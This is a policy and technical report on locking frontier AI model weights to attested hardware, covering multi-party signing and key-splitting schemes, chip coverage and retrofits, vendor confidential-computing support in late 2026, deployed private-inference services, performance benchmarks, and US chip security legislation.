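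The chip maker can do the same thing less visibly through firmware, since an update can change chips that customers already own. Baker and colleagues, writing about international agreements, say that states using an untrusted company's design must stop the company from abusing its usual authority to sign updates. They add that revocation is a common feature of cryptographic systems, so a stolen key need not create a permanent vulnerability. After revocation, chips can reject the stolen key, but weights that the thief has already decrypted remain exposed.

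States could let the chip maker write the firmware but require other signatures before a chip accepts it. Petrie and Aarne describe how flexHEG could do this. The device computes a hash of the new firmware and checks each signature against a stored list of authorised signers. It ignores unknown signers, counts each authorised signer once, and installs the update if at least *k* of the *n* authorised signers have signed. The chip maker then cannot change the rules on its own, though the other signers need enough expertise to find a hidden flaw in what they are signing.

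### National regulators

A regulator can consider people who have no contract with the developer but might be harmed by its model. It can also demand information and punish violations. Hardware cannot replace the regulator's judgement. *Resourced Authority* explains that a chip can attest to quantities it can measure, such as operations, tokens or running time, but someone outside the chip has to decide whether there was harm.

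To keep control after the first approval, the regulator would have to renew permission regularly. Petrie and colleagues argue that a time-limited licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block an order to stop. The chip therefore has to stop when it receives no renewal. As a result, a cyberattack on the regulator's office or a long government shutdown could halt every chip that depends on the office for renewals.

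The same mechanism could let a government cut off a rival. Under Al Ramiah and colleagues' licensing proposal, an authority could stop a chip from working by refusing to renew its license if someone moved the chip to a prohibited country or if export controls changed. A government could use that power to enforce a safety agreement or to win a trade dispute.

Some designs would also make the choice of regulator hard to reverse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an off-switch design that stores the public keys for checking licences in memory that cannot be changed after manufacture. This would prevent an attacker from replacing the licensing authority with a false one. But if the authority's private key leaked, or its government became untrustworthy, nobody could remove the authority's public key from chips already in use.

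As a safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip accept an operating licence from any of several states. This works well against a government trying to cut off a rival, because if five states could each license a chip, all five would have to refuse before it stopped. The same rule would be poor for releasing weights, because a thief would need to compromise only one of the five. An agreement that uses both licences and locked weights should therefore set a different threshold for each.

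### Multilateral bodies

A body of several states could prevent any one of them from unlocking a model or rewriting the rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, every member of a small group of major states, called approvers, would have to sign each firmware update. Smaller states could share one seat. Each update would expire after a period such as three months, so that owners could not keep using old rules. If the group failed to agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the existing update.

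Requiring unanimous approval protects each approver from the others, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks block any new restriction. Without a way to extend the current version, one state could make every device lock by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie consider a worse case, in which a state secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's.

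Easier extensions create a different way to cheat. If one signature is enough to extend a version, a state could publicly agree to a stricter update and secretly extend the old version for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and blocks conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to future research.

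Majority voting avoids deadlock but lets states combine against one member. Three of five states could approve rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by a fourth. They might also remove the other two, since Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change who can approve later updates. Major states would probably insist on a veto, at least over membership.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update, which would be useful for locked weights. A majority might be enough to repair a security flaw, while a rule allowing chips to export readable weights could require every signature, because members can reverse an overly strict rule at the next update but cannot recall weights that have left the hardware.

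### Splitting a key five ways

One established way to make several parties approve a model's release together, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, is Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key so that a chosen number of holders can reconstruct it. For a three-of-five rule, the device that generates the weight key *s* chooses two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and defines

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. It gives the five holders f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5), then erases *s*, *a* and *b*. Any three points determine the curve and therefore reveal *s*, which is its value at x = 0. Two points reveal nothing about *s*, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both.

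Suppose that an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each holder, and that each holder is available 95% of the time when someone makes a legitimate request. The chance that the attacker gets at least three shares is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The same calculation gives the results for other rules.

| Rule | Attacker can recover the key | Legitimate request succeeds |
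|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 95% |
| Any one of five | 23% | More than 99.99% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 99.88% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 97.7% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 77% |

Requiring three of five key holders is safer and more reliable than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five is safer still, but nearly a quarter of legitimate requests would fail. That might be acceptable for a model that a few machines load once a year, but not for a commercial service that starts new machines every hour.

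The holders also have to combine their shares safely. If they send the shares to an ordinary server, whoever controls that server gets the whole key. Each holder should instead independently check the receiving TEE's attestation and encrypt its share for that TEE, which then reconstructs the key internally.

Even then, the rule splits only the power to release the key. All five holders might rely on the same chip maker's certificates. If there is a 5% chance that an attacker can make that company certify a false device, and the holders accept any device it certifies, the overall risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9988, or about 5.1%. Splitting the key five ways would then do almost nothing to prevent theft. The holders would need another check on the device, such as a list of individual chips they had inspected.

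The calculation also assumes that the holders fail independently, which is doubtful if they use the same suppliers. Suppose each holder's 5% risk includes a 1% chance of a flaw in a hardware security module that all five bought from one company. An attacker who finds the flaw gets every share, so the three-of-five rule fails about 1.1% of the time, nine times as often as before. Buying from different suppliers would help, but products from different companies can contain the same software library or security chip.

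Allied states are not independent either. They share intelligence and networks, so an intruder in one government may find a route into another. And if three of the five holders are allies and the leading one can persuade the other two, it can release the key, or block its release, without compromising any other holder.

The 95% availability figure has the same weakness, because a government's refusal is not a random event like a power cut. Three allies might answer every request for years and then all refuse on the same day, during a dispute with the state that needs the model.

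## How many chips must take part

A key holder's refusal affects only chips that need the key. A chip with a readable copy of the weights can run the model without permission. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the lock.

A developer protecting its own encrypted model needs binding only on the chips that run it. Other chips don't need to support binding, because a thief who loads the encrypted file onto them can't decrypt it. Enforcing a rule that no frontier model may run without binding requires support on a much larger share and wider range of accelerators. Every large pool of capable chips, regardless of who made or owns them, must support binding or be subject to another check, such as inspection.

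### How far each proposal reaches

The table covers the main proposals that lock weights or confine them to a building. The first five protect a developer's model, and the last two enforce a rule.

| Proposal | Chips that must take part | Hardware it assumes | Chips outside the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential inference: Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Those running the model | Existing chips, with bridging where native support is missing | Cannot decrypt the model |
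| Weight Custody Manifest | The customer's machines | Existing confidential processors and GPUs | Cannot decrypt the model |
| Secure inference data centre: RAND | Those in the building | Existing chips | Could run a copy that got out |
| Secure weight module: Gekker and colleagues | The modules | New devices | Cannot decrypt the model |
| SL5 draft: Thiergart and colleagues | Those in Weight Enclaves | New generations of commercial accelerators | Cannot decrypt the model |
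| Model locking: Al Ramiah and colleagues | All those used for large or high-risk training | New chips | Need audits and a watch on model releases |
| FlexHEG under a treaty: Aarne and Petrie | Those in the main AI data centres | New or retrofitted hardware | Need other evidence that no large training run is under way |

A rule can go unenforced even if almost all chips support binding. If 99% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted supported it, 202,000 would not. Shavit gives the example of a training run that used 4,000 H100s for a year. If the 202,000 chips were each as fast as an H100, they could carry out about 50 runs of that size at once. A state that planned to break the rule would choose those chips, so binding on the other 99% would do little to stop it.

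Even smaller pools matter once someone has a readable copy of a model's weights, because about 16 H100s can run a one-terabyte model. An agreement can exempt pools of a few hundred chips only while the weights of every locked model remain unreadable.

Chips also end up where regulators don't expect them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that US authorities broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, more than the number required in Shavit's example.

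Gomes wants developers to be able to distribute weights widely while hardware monitors how people use them. This would require more chips to take part than any other proposal, because anyone can run a readable model on an ordinary computer. Gomes lists a cap on the computing power available to unattested workloads as one safeguard, but only chips with the mechanism can apply it. Encrypting the released weights for compliant chips, as flexHEG's designers suggested, would prevent new models from running on chips without the mechanism, but people could still run the readable models they have already downloaded.

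### New chips, retrofits and firmware

Rules that depend on wide coverage have to account for the chips people already own. Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to add flexHEG's rule-checking processor and enclosure to accelerators.

Integrated hardware is part of the chip or its circuit board. It offers the best security because signals that never leave the chip are hard to alter, but it needs the chip maker's help and cannot be added to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the older generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the transition would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

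The design stage may now be faster. OpenAI (2026) says that it and Broadcom took nine months to bring Jalapeño, OpenAI's own inference chip, from initial design to tapeout, with some help from OpenAI's models. The replacement stage depends on how quickly buyers install new chips, and Petrie and Aarne expect it to take longer if growth in computing power slows. Their estimate also concerns frontier development, and weight binding would require replacing more chips than that, because an old chip that is no use for training the next model can still run a stolen one.

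Retrofitted hardware avoids much of the wait, because another company can make it and technicians can add it to finished accelerators. They might plug a rule-checking processor into a spare drive slot, or replace the network card or the controller that manages the server. Retrofitting requires less cooperation from the chip maker, which helps if the maker is outside the scheme, but the owner would still have to let the technicians in. Petrie and Aarne think retrofitting could be especially important for countries that cannot buy NVIDIA's newest chips, or for a treaty concluded without years of preparation.

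Retrofits also have weaknesses. An attacker can disconnect an added part more easily than a built-in one, so the accelerator may need a retrofitted enclosure too. Someone could also divert chips between the factory and the workshop, keeping them out of the scheme. A processor that reads GPU memory from a spare slot would conflict with NVIDIA's confidential mode, which in 2025 blocked such access by other companies' devices. NVIDIA might have to change the mode before a chip could use it alongside such a processor.

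A firmware update is quicker still and could add an operating licence to existing chips. But it relies on the chip's existing security and cannot add a tamper-resistant enclosure. Auditors would also find firmware harder to check on a proprietary chip than on a separate open-source processor.

### Which accelerators had support in late 2026

Proposals that rely on existing chips need confidential computing on the accelerator, or at least a secure connection between the accelerator and a protected processor. Support for these features varied by manufacturer, chip generation, and sometimes even among products that use the same silicon.

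#### NVIDIA

NVIDIA's support was the most developed. The H100 shipped with a confidential mode in July 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an early 2026 blog post by elsiejang1. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a compatibility list for one of its software systems, includes the H100, H200, B200 and one version of the RTX Pro 6000.

Not all hardware with a Blackwell GPU supports confidential computing. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirms that the DGX Spark, a small computer whose GB10 chip includes a Blackwell GPU, lacks it.

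Driver support also limits how many chips can be protected together. NVIDIA's release notes for its r580 driver described a Blackwell mode that gave each protected virtual machine a single GPU. Protection for several B200s at once came later. A user in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, reported eight-GPU systems working with the 590 driver. A developer could therefore own suitable chips for some time before it could protect a large model on them.

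#### Google

Google announced the TPU 8tx, its first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, on 9 November 2026. It uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, which Google introduced in April for training (Tom's Hardware, *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*). The 8tx has a different network and an AMD host processor instead of Google's own Axion.

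The AMD processor extends its protected environment to the TPUs. It checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Google has not explained its choice of host, but TechRadar suggests that Google's audited confidential computing software runs only on AMD and Intel processors.

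Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the 8tx as "coming soon", and according to Google's documentation, customers still could not attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines in mid-November. Google had already used an AMD-based TEE with the older Trillium TPUs in its own service, as The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reported a year earlier. A chip maker can therefore have protection for its own services that it does not sell to its cloud customers.

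The 8tx suggests that Google could keep the accelerator and change the host, an option between new silicon and a retrofit. But the accelerator would have to prove its identity and protect its memory, which older chips may not be able to do.

Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, says that Google has nearly 100 TPU customers and now lets customers install the chips in their own data centres. Model owners need attestation more there, and regulators have more sites to check.

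#### AMD, Amazon and OpenAI

In early 2026 AMD's Instinct GPUs had no secure enclave of their own, according to elsiejang1, but they could join the trusted execution environment (TEE) of an AMD processor through an encrypted, authenticated connection. This improves on basic bridging, which sends weights to the accelerator unencrypted, but the developer still has to trust the processor's TEE, which researchers have attacked.

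Amazon's Trainium had no on-chip memory encryption at that time either. Amazon's Nitro System isolates customers' machines and can check that approved software is running before anyone decrypts the weights. But Nitro's enclaves had historically run only on the main processor.

OpenAI asked for attested accelerators in 2024, but it did not mention confidential computing or attestation when it announced its Jalapeño chip in June 2026. It planned to start deploying the chip by the end of that year. Jalapeño may have these features, but it should not be counted as supporting binding until OpenAI describes them.

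### Protection across linked chips

A frontier model needs support on more than one chip. A one-terabyte model does not fit on eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes, enough for the weights and some working data.

| System | Largest protected group | Links between accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | Eight GPUs and four switches | Not encrypted |
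| NVIDIA HGX B200 and B300 | Eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Google TPU 8tx | Not stated | Not stated |
| AMD Instinct, AWS Trainium and OpenAI Jalapeño | Not stated | Not stated |

NVIDIA removed link encryption from the eight-GPU mode of the H100 and H200 to improve performance, so anyone who could tap the connections inside the server could read what the GPUs exchanged. Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits for these links, and NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal inference speed with protection on.

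NVIDIA says Rubin, which protects a whole rack, is now in full production. With 288 gigabytes per GPU, the rack has about 20 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with several trillion parameters.

TechRadar reports that key security details of the TPU 8tx remain unpublished. AMD says that weights stay encrypted "in transit", but it is unclear whether that includes the network between TPUs. This matters for large models because each chip holds 216 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model would need at least five chips.

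Current NVIDIA hardware can run a finished model inside one protected group of GPUs. Training is harder because it can span many racks. Meta's 16,000-GPU cluster for Llama 3 would fill 223 racks of 72 GPUs, so the protection would also have to cover the network between racks. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA might have to relax its block on other devices' access to GPU memory to make confidential computing efficient across many servers. Model locking depends on protecting large training clusters, because its chips must encrypt the weights from the start of training.

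### A fleet with 60% support

Developers increasingly use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's own accelerators. elsiejang1 argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

A hypothetical developer has one million equally fast accelerators, 60% of which support binding. It can run its best model on only those 600,000, or run it on all one million by putting a plaintext copy on the other 400,000.

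If the developer uses only the protected chips, it gives up 40% of its capacity for that model. With a 2% slowdown, NVIDIA's best reported case, the 600,000 protected chips do the work of 588,000 ordinary ones. If demand would keep 800,000 ordinary chips busy, the developer can meet about 74% of it. Replacing the 400,000 unsupported chips at $30,000 each would cost $12 billion, not including buildings or power.

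Using all one million chips avoids that cost but leaves the model unprotected, because 400,000 of them would hold plaintext weights that a thief could take instead of the encrypted copies. Suppose the model runs on groups of 16 chips, and each group holding plaintext has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of having its weights stolen. If the whole fleet holds plaintext, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 99.8%. If only the 400,000 chips do, the chance is still 92%, even if nobody breaks into the protected groups.

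The developer also can't divide a server between the two approaches. NVIDIA requires every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode and belong to the same protected virtual machine. A model that needs only two GPUs would occupy an entire eight-GPU server unless the developer ran other work inside the same virtual machine.

### When partial coverage helps

Supporters of binding can reply that a developer doesn't have to protect everything. It could run its most dangerous model on the 600,000 protected chips and older models on the other 400,000, so the 40% loss would apply only to that model, not to the company's total computing power. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar division in the SL5 draft, which lets AI models run research experiments on machines outside the Weight Enclaves but still inside the isolated network.

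This works only if no readable copy of the protected model exists elsewhere, including backups and intermediate versions from training. The developer must also avoid running the model on spare unsupported chips when demand is high. A key service that requires attestation helps, because those chips cannot get the key unless someone makes an exception. The models on the unprotected chips must be ones whose theft the developer could accept. A smaller model trained on the best model's answers may have many of the same dangerous abilities.

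Partial coverage can help even when a plaintext copy exists, if that copy is kept somewhere much safer. A developer might keep plaintext weights on 4,000 chips in its own guarded building and send only encrypted weights to partners abroad. Under the same assumptions as before, the annual chance of theft from those 4,000 chips would be about 2.5%, and guards might reduce it further. Binding would protect the model from the partners' staff, but not from someone who got into the developer's building.

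Partial coverage helps a regulator less, because evaders can choose which chips to use. Gomes cites 2025 figures from Epoch AI that put the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%. A scheme that covered only American clusters would therefore leave out at least a quarter of the total. Adding all of China's clusters would reduce this to about a tenth, but would probably require Chinese chip makers to take part or accept retrofits. The owners of the remaining tenth could still train a frontier model if they pooled enough of their chips, so inspectors would need to know where those chips were.

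The uncovered share might also grow in response to the rule. Gomes quotes a warning from earlier research that people who lose access to controlled chips turn to smuggling, uncontrolled chips or larger numbers of weaker ones. A lock that made approved chips slow or expensive to use would give buyers a reason to choose manufacturers outside the scheme.

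## What had been deployed by the end of 2026

By late 2026, a developer could buy chips that would keep model weights encrypted outside a protected environment, but few companies said publicly that they used them this way. Most confidential computing in everyday AI services protected users' prompts.

The table sorts the main systems by how far they had progressed. A production service is open to customers, a developer preview is an early release for testing, a prototype demonstrates an idea, and a paper design has no working device. None of these systems was a "limited pilot".

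| System | Status | What it protects | Who holds the keys | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Production | User's data | User's device and the attested server | Researchers can study part of the source code |
| Meta Private Processing | Production | User's data | User's device and the attested server | Two detailed audits |
| Google Private AI Compute | Production | User's data | User's device and the attested server | One audit, published in summary |
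| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted tier | Production | Customer's data | Customer | Intel's attestation service; independent audits planned |
| Microsoft's secure key release | Production | Whatever the customer encrypts, which could include weights | Microsoft's service, under the customer's policy | Customers can check where their keys were created |
| Corvex Secure Model Weights | On the market, no customer named | Weights | Not stated | Not stated |
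| Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview | Weights | Key broker | Public tests with synthetic evidence |
| Leased model by Mithril Security | Prototype | Weights and user's data | Not specified | Not stated |
| Secure weight module and model locking | Paper designs | Weights | Undecided for the module; an oversight body for model locking | No device to check |

### Private inference at Apple, Meta and Google

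Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which lets people use AI on their WhatsApp messages. Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs on its TPUs, in November 2025.

The companies running these services promise that even they cannot read what users send. The user's device encrypts each request so that only software inside an attested server can read it. Apple also hides the sender's identity by passing requests through relays run by two other companies, Fastly and Cloudflare. As a result, an attacker who has tampered with one server cannot steer a particular person's requests to it. This protects users well, but it would not protect weights, because every server that runs a model holds the same weights and a thief can attack whichever one is easiest to reach.

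Apple inspects the hardware unusually closely. It X-rays and photographs the circuit boards during manufacture, compares the images with a reference, and checks a sample of the machines again after installing them. These checks could expose a spying device added on the way to the data centre.

Outside reviewers have found mistakes in these systems. The security company Trail of Bits discovered that Meta's attestations did not include a fresh number chosen by the user's device. An attacker who physically extracted a key from one server could therefore have reused its old attestation indefinitely to impersonate that server. Meta fixed the flaw. In a weight-binding scheme, the same mistake could lead a key holder to send the weight key to an impostor.

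Trail of Bits also rated Meta's lack of reproducible builds as high severity, because changing a single instruction in one program could add a backdoor. Meta had made some progress by the end of 2025, but neither it nor Apple had fully reproducible builds. Google had not published the source code of its service, only a summary of an audit by the security firm NCC. Outside experts could not fully confirm what an approved program did, although users could confirm that a server was running it.

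### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, began offering similar protection to business customers on 16 September 2026 through a new encrypted tier of Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. The tier runs on Intel or AMD processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE), connected to NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service that encrypts data with the customer's own keys at both ends of inference. Cohere registers the approved hardware and software measurements with Intel's Trust Authority, which checks each protected virtual machine against them when it starts. Cohere says every answer also comes with an attestation report. But Kerner found it unclear whether the system verifies the machine for each request or only at startup.

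Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that the software does not log or leak data. Until auditors confirm this, a customer can verify that Cohere's approved program is running but has to rely largely on Cohere for what the program does. Intel provides a check from outside Cohere, though it also makes some of the processors it vouches for.

### Why hiding prompts does not bind weights

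The user's device encrypts a prompt before sending it to a protected server, but the operator may store the model weights as an ordinary file and copy them into the TEE when the server starts. Inside the TEE, the weights get the same isolation as the prompt, so an administrator cannot read them from the running machine. Anyone with access to the original file can still copy it.

Cohere's Model Vault shows why an operator may have little reason to encrypt its stored model. Customers pay for Model Vault to keep their data private from Cohere. Encrypting the stored model would protect Cohere from theft, but it would not make customers' data more private.

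One test of whether a service has bound its weights would be to copy the stored model onto an unapproved server with suitable chips. If the model runs there, the weights are not bound, however well the service hides prompts. A developer could also release a weight key only to attested machines and still approve a program that records every conversation.

A private inference service makes binding easier to add, because the operator already has the TEEs, the attestation system and a program that auditors may have examined. The operator would still have to encrypt the stored weights, set up a key service that checks attestations, and delete any unencrypted copies.

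### Commercial protection for weights

On 12 March 2026 the company Corvex launched Secure Model Weights for developers who run their models on someone else's servers. According to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds*, the product uses remote attestation to check the hardware before decrypting the weights. It combines Intel's trusted execution environment with NVIDIA's confidential mode and builds on the open-source project Confidential Containers.

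Corvex exchanges keys using ML-KEM-768, the middle of three standard strengths of ML-KEM. This guards against a thief who records the exchange to decrypt it later, but not against one who extracts the key from a working machine.

BriefGlance summarises Corvex's claims but names no customer or independent audit of the product, and it does not say who controls the key service. If Corvex does, a developer would be trusting Corvex instead of the cloud provider, which might be an improvement, but the developer would still not hold the key.

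BriefGlance also reports that the weights stay encrypted within GPU memory. That cannot be literally true of an H100, and accounts differ on whether it is true of Blackwell, so a buyer would need to ask Corvex which GPU it uses and where the weights are decrypted.

Physical attacks are a particular concern on third-party servers. In 2025 researchers broke NVIDIA's confidential mode, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX using commercially available equipment costing less than $1,000. It included an interposer, a small board that sits in the path of a computer's signals. A cloud company's technicians would have the access such an attack requires, though they would risk prosecution and the loss of the company's business.

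A developer could try weight binding with Microsoft's existing key release service, without a specialised product. Such a deployment might leave no public trace, so the shortage of named customers is only weak evidence that nobody binds weights this way, though it is better evidence that outsiders have had little chance to examine the results.

### What the leading developers say

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all worked on confidential computing, but a company can promise to protect weights, or study how to do so, without saying that any protection is running.

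#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. A 2025 version required the company, for models above a certain level of risk, to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and states using broad, untargeted methods, but not states that target Anthropic with novel attacks.

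That commits Anthropic to a result, which it could achieve without encrypting weights in use. RAND's benchmarks first include confidential computing at SL4, a level meant to stop stronger attackers than most of those in Anthropic's policy.

Voluntary commitments can also change. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the third version of the policy withdrew an earlier promise not to release potentially unsafe models. The change concerned releases, not weight security, but it is a reason to rely more on protections already operating than on those in a company's policy.

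Anthropic's most detailed work on encrypted weights is research it wrote with Pattern Labs on how a developer could design and build a service that uses them. It does not establish that Anthropic runs its Claude models this way.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2024 post on secure infrastructure described GPUs that would decrypt weights only for authorised parties as a technology that needed investment. OpenAI later referred to "hardware-backed security" in partnerships with governments. This is closer to a statement of deployment but too vague to count as one, because the phrase could mean encrypted weights or merely that servers check their firmware when they start.

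OpenAI has said more about protecting users' data. During a lawsuit in which *The New York Times* sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations, the company said its long-term plans included encrypting messages on users' devices so that even it could not read them. In the abstract for a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses confidential computing and attestation as ways to protect users' data while still detecting misuse. Tetali calls the subject "an open area of exploration". The abstract does not mention model weights or announce a service.

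#### Google

Google is the furthest along of the three in production, because its Private AI Compute already processes users' requests on protected TPUs. Cloud customers could eventually use Google's TPU 8tx to protect their own models.

Neither product shows how Google DeepMind protects the weights of its Gemini models. A protected server can hide a user's prompt even if the operator keeps a readable copy of the model elsewhere, and a company can sell secure chips to others without using them for all of its own models.

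An outsider therefore cannot tell from these documents whether any of the three companies keeps a frontier model encrypted everywhere except inside attested hardware. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details that could help an attacker, but they could disclose the share of their servers that use attested key release, or publish an auditor's finding, without revealing their keys or network layout.

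### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the announcement in which Amodei gives two main reasons for the delay, stronger security for the model weights and better alignment. He adds that no security incident prompted it.

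Neither the passage nor two news accounts of the essay mention a hardware measure. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) covers outside evaluators and stronger controls on misuse, but not encrypted weights or attested chips.

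Amodei also writes that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of security than Anthropic had in November, when it was about to train one. He doesn't specify what protections the company was using, but the admission is still more informative than those of most developers.

Six weeks might be enough to restrict staff access, tighten limits on outgoing data or turn on confidential mode for some existing GPUs, but not to design new chips. A lock across all of Anthropic's hardware would be especially difficult in that time, because the company also uses Google's and Amazon's accelerators, which support confidential computing less completely than NVIDIA's. Amodei has said the delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

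### What protection costs in speed

Developers would have less reason to adopt encrypted weights if protection made their models much slower. The most detailed recent measurements of the effect on speed are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai. The paper compares protected and unprotected runs on the same server, with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

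The main test of a finished model used MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters. The training tests used two in-house models with about 41 billion and 43 billion parameters.

| Workload | GPUs | Loss from protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests with MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating text | 4 B200s | About 1.5% |
| The same | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| Answering requests with well-configured software | 1 B200 | Under 1% |
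| Answering requests with unmodified software in a slower mode | 1 B200 | 35% to 39% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10% to 13% |

The large range comes mainly from how the processor and the GPUs communicate. Each time the processor gives a GPU a task, the instruction crosses an encrypted channel. Sending an instruction took 3.45 microseconds without this protection and 15.7 microseconds with it. Generating text involves a great many instructions, so these small delays add up.

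Asad and Grunseid showed the effect with a small program that imitated one step of text generation and sent about 181 tasks to the GPU. Protection increased the step's duration from 2,644 microseconds to 6,358, a factor of 2.4. They then had the software record the tasks in advance and submit them together as a CUDA graph. The protected step now took 2,589 microseconds, 4% longer than an unprotected step that also used a CUDA graph, so protection had hardly slowed the GPU's arithmetic.

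The second main slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, and better software cannot remove it. MiniMax-M2.7 lost less speed on four GPUs than on eight because splitting it across fewer chips required less communication. Training involves much more of this traffic. If protection reduces training speed by 10% to 13%, a 100-day run would take 111 to 115 days.

Loading the weights is also slower, though a developer might barely notice on a server that runs for weeks. The encrypted connection to each GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second. A one-terabyte model split equally among eight GPUs would take about 12.5 seconds to transfer if all eight connections ran at full speed. The key service, attestation and starting the protected virtual machine would add time that Asad and Grunseid did not measure.

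In tests, confidential mode did not increase energy use, and it took up a fixed amount of memory, about 700 megabytes per GPU. It also turns off detailed GPU profiling, because the information that helps an engineer speed up a program could help an attacker infer secrets. A developer would probably have to tune its software on an unprotected machine, using random numbers in place of the real weights.

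These results agree with NVIDIA's claim of up to 98% of normal speed. However, they apply to a single server, and large training runs need many servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure encrypted traffic between servers or test whether the protection could stop an attacker.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested an older GPU, the 80-gigabyte H100, with two sizes of model. Confidential mode caused a fairly steady loss of throughput as the number of simultaneous requests grew. It could also make the larger model reach its limit with fewer requests, so operators cannot plan for busy periods using the average slowdown alone.

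Cost is no longer a strong objection to using encrypted weights when running finished models on recent chips, provided the developer configures the software well. It remains a larger concern for training. Cohere charges nothing extra for its encrypted tier, which is consistent with a low cost for running models, although the company may be absorbing the cost to attract customers.

### American law and standards

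The main American proposals on chip security did not require developers to bind weights to hardware. The Chip Security Act, the bill closest to the governance mechanisms that CNAS and RAND had suggested, was about finding smuggled chips.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On 18 November, Rehman wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that negotiations were continuing and that a final text was expected in December.

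The bill had evidently not become law by 2 December, when *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed it among the measures Amodei wanted Congress to pass.

The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, such as periodic inspections. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner might have time to move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrived.

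A weight lock alone would not satisfy this requirement, because encrypting a model does not reveal where a chip is. The committee's text also applies only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not cover a developer's own American data centre.

An amendment that Huizenga (2026) proposed in June takes a slower approach, in which the government would first assess possible mechanisms and develop incentives for companies to adopt them. The amendment refers to chips illegally "diverted or accessed", which could extend the bill from smuggling to unauthorised use of a chip that has not moved. It still concerns access to the chip rather than to a particular model.

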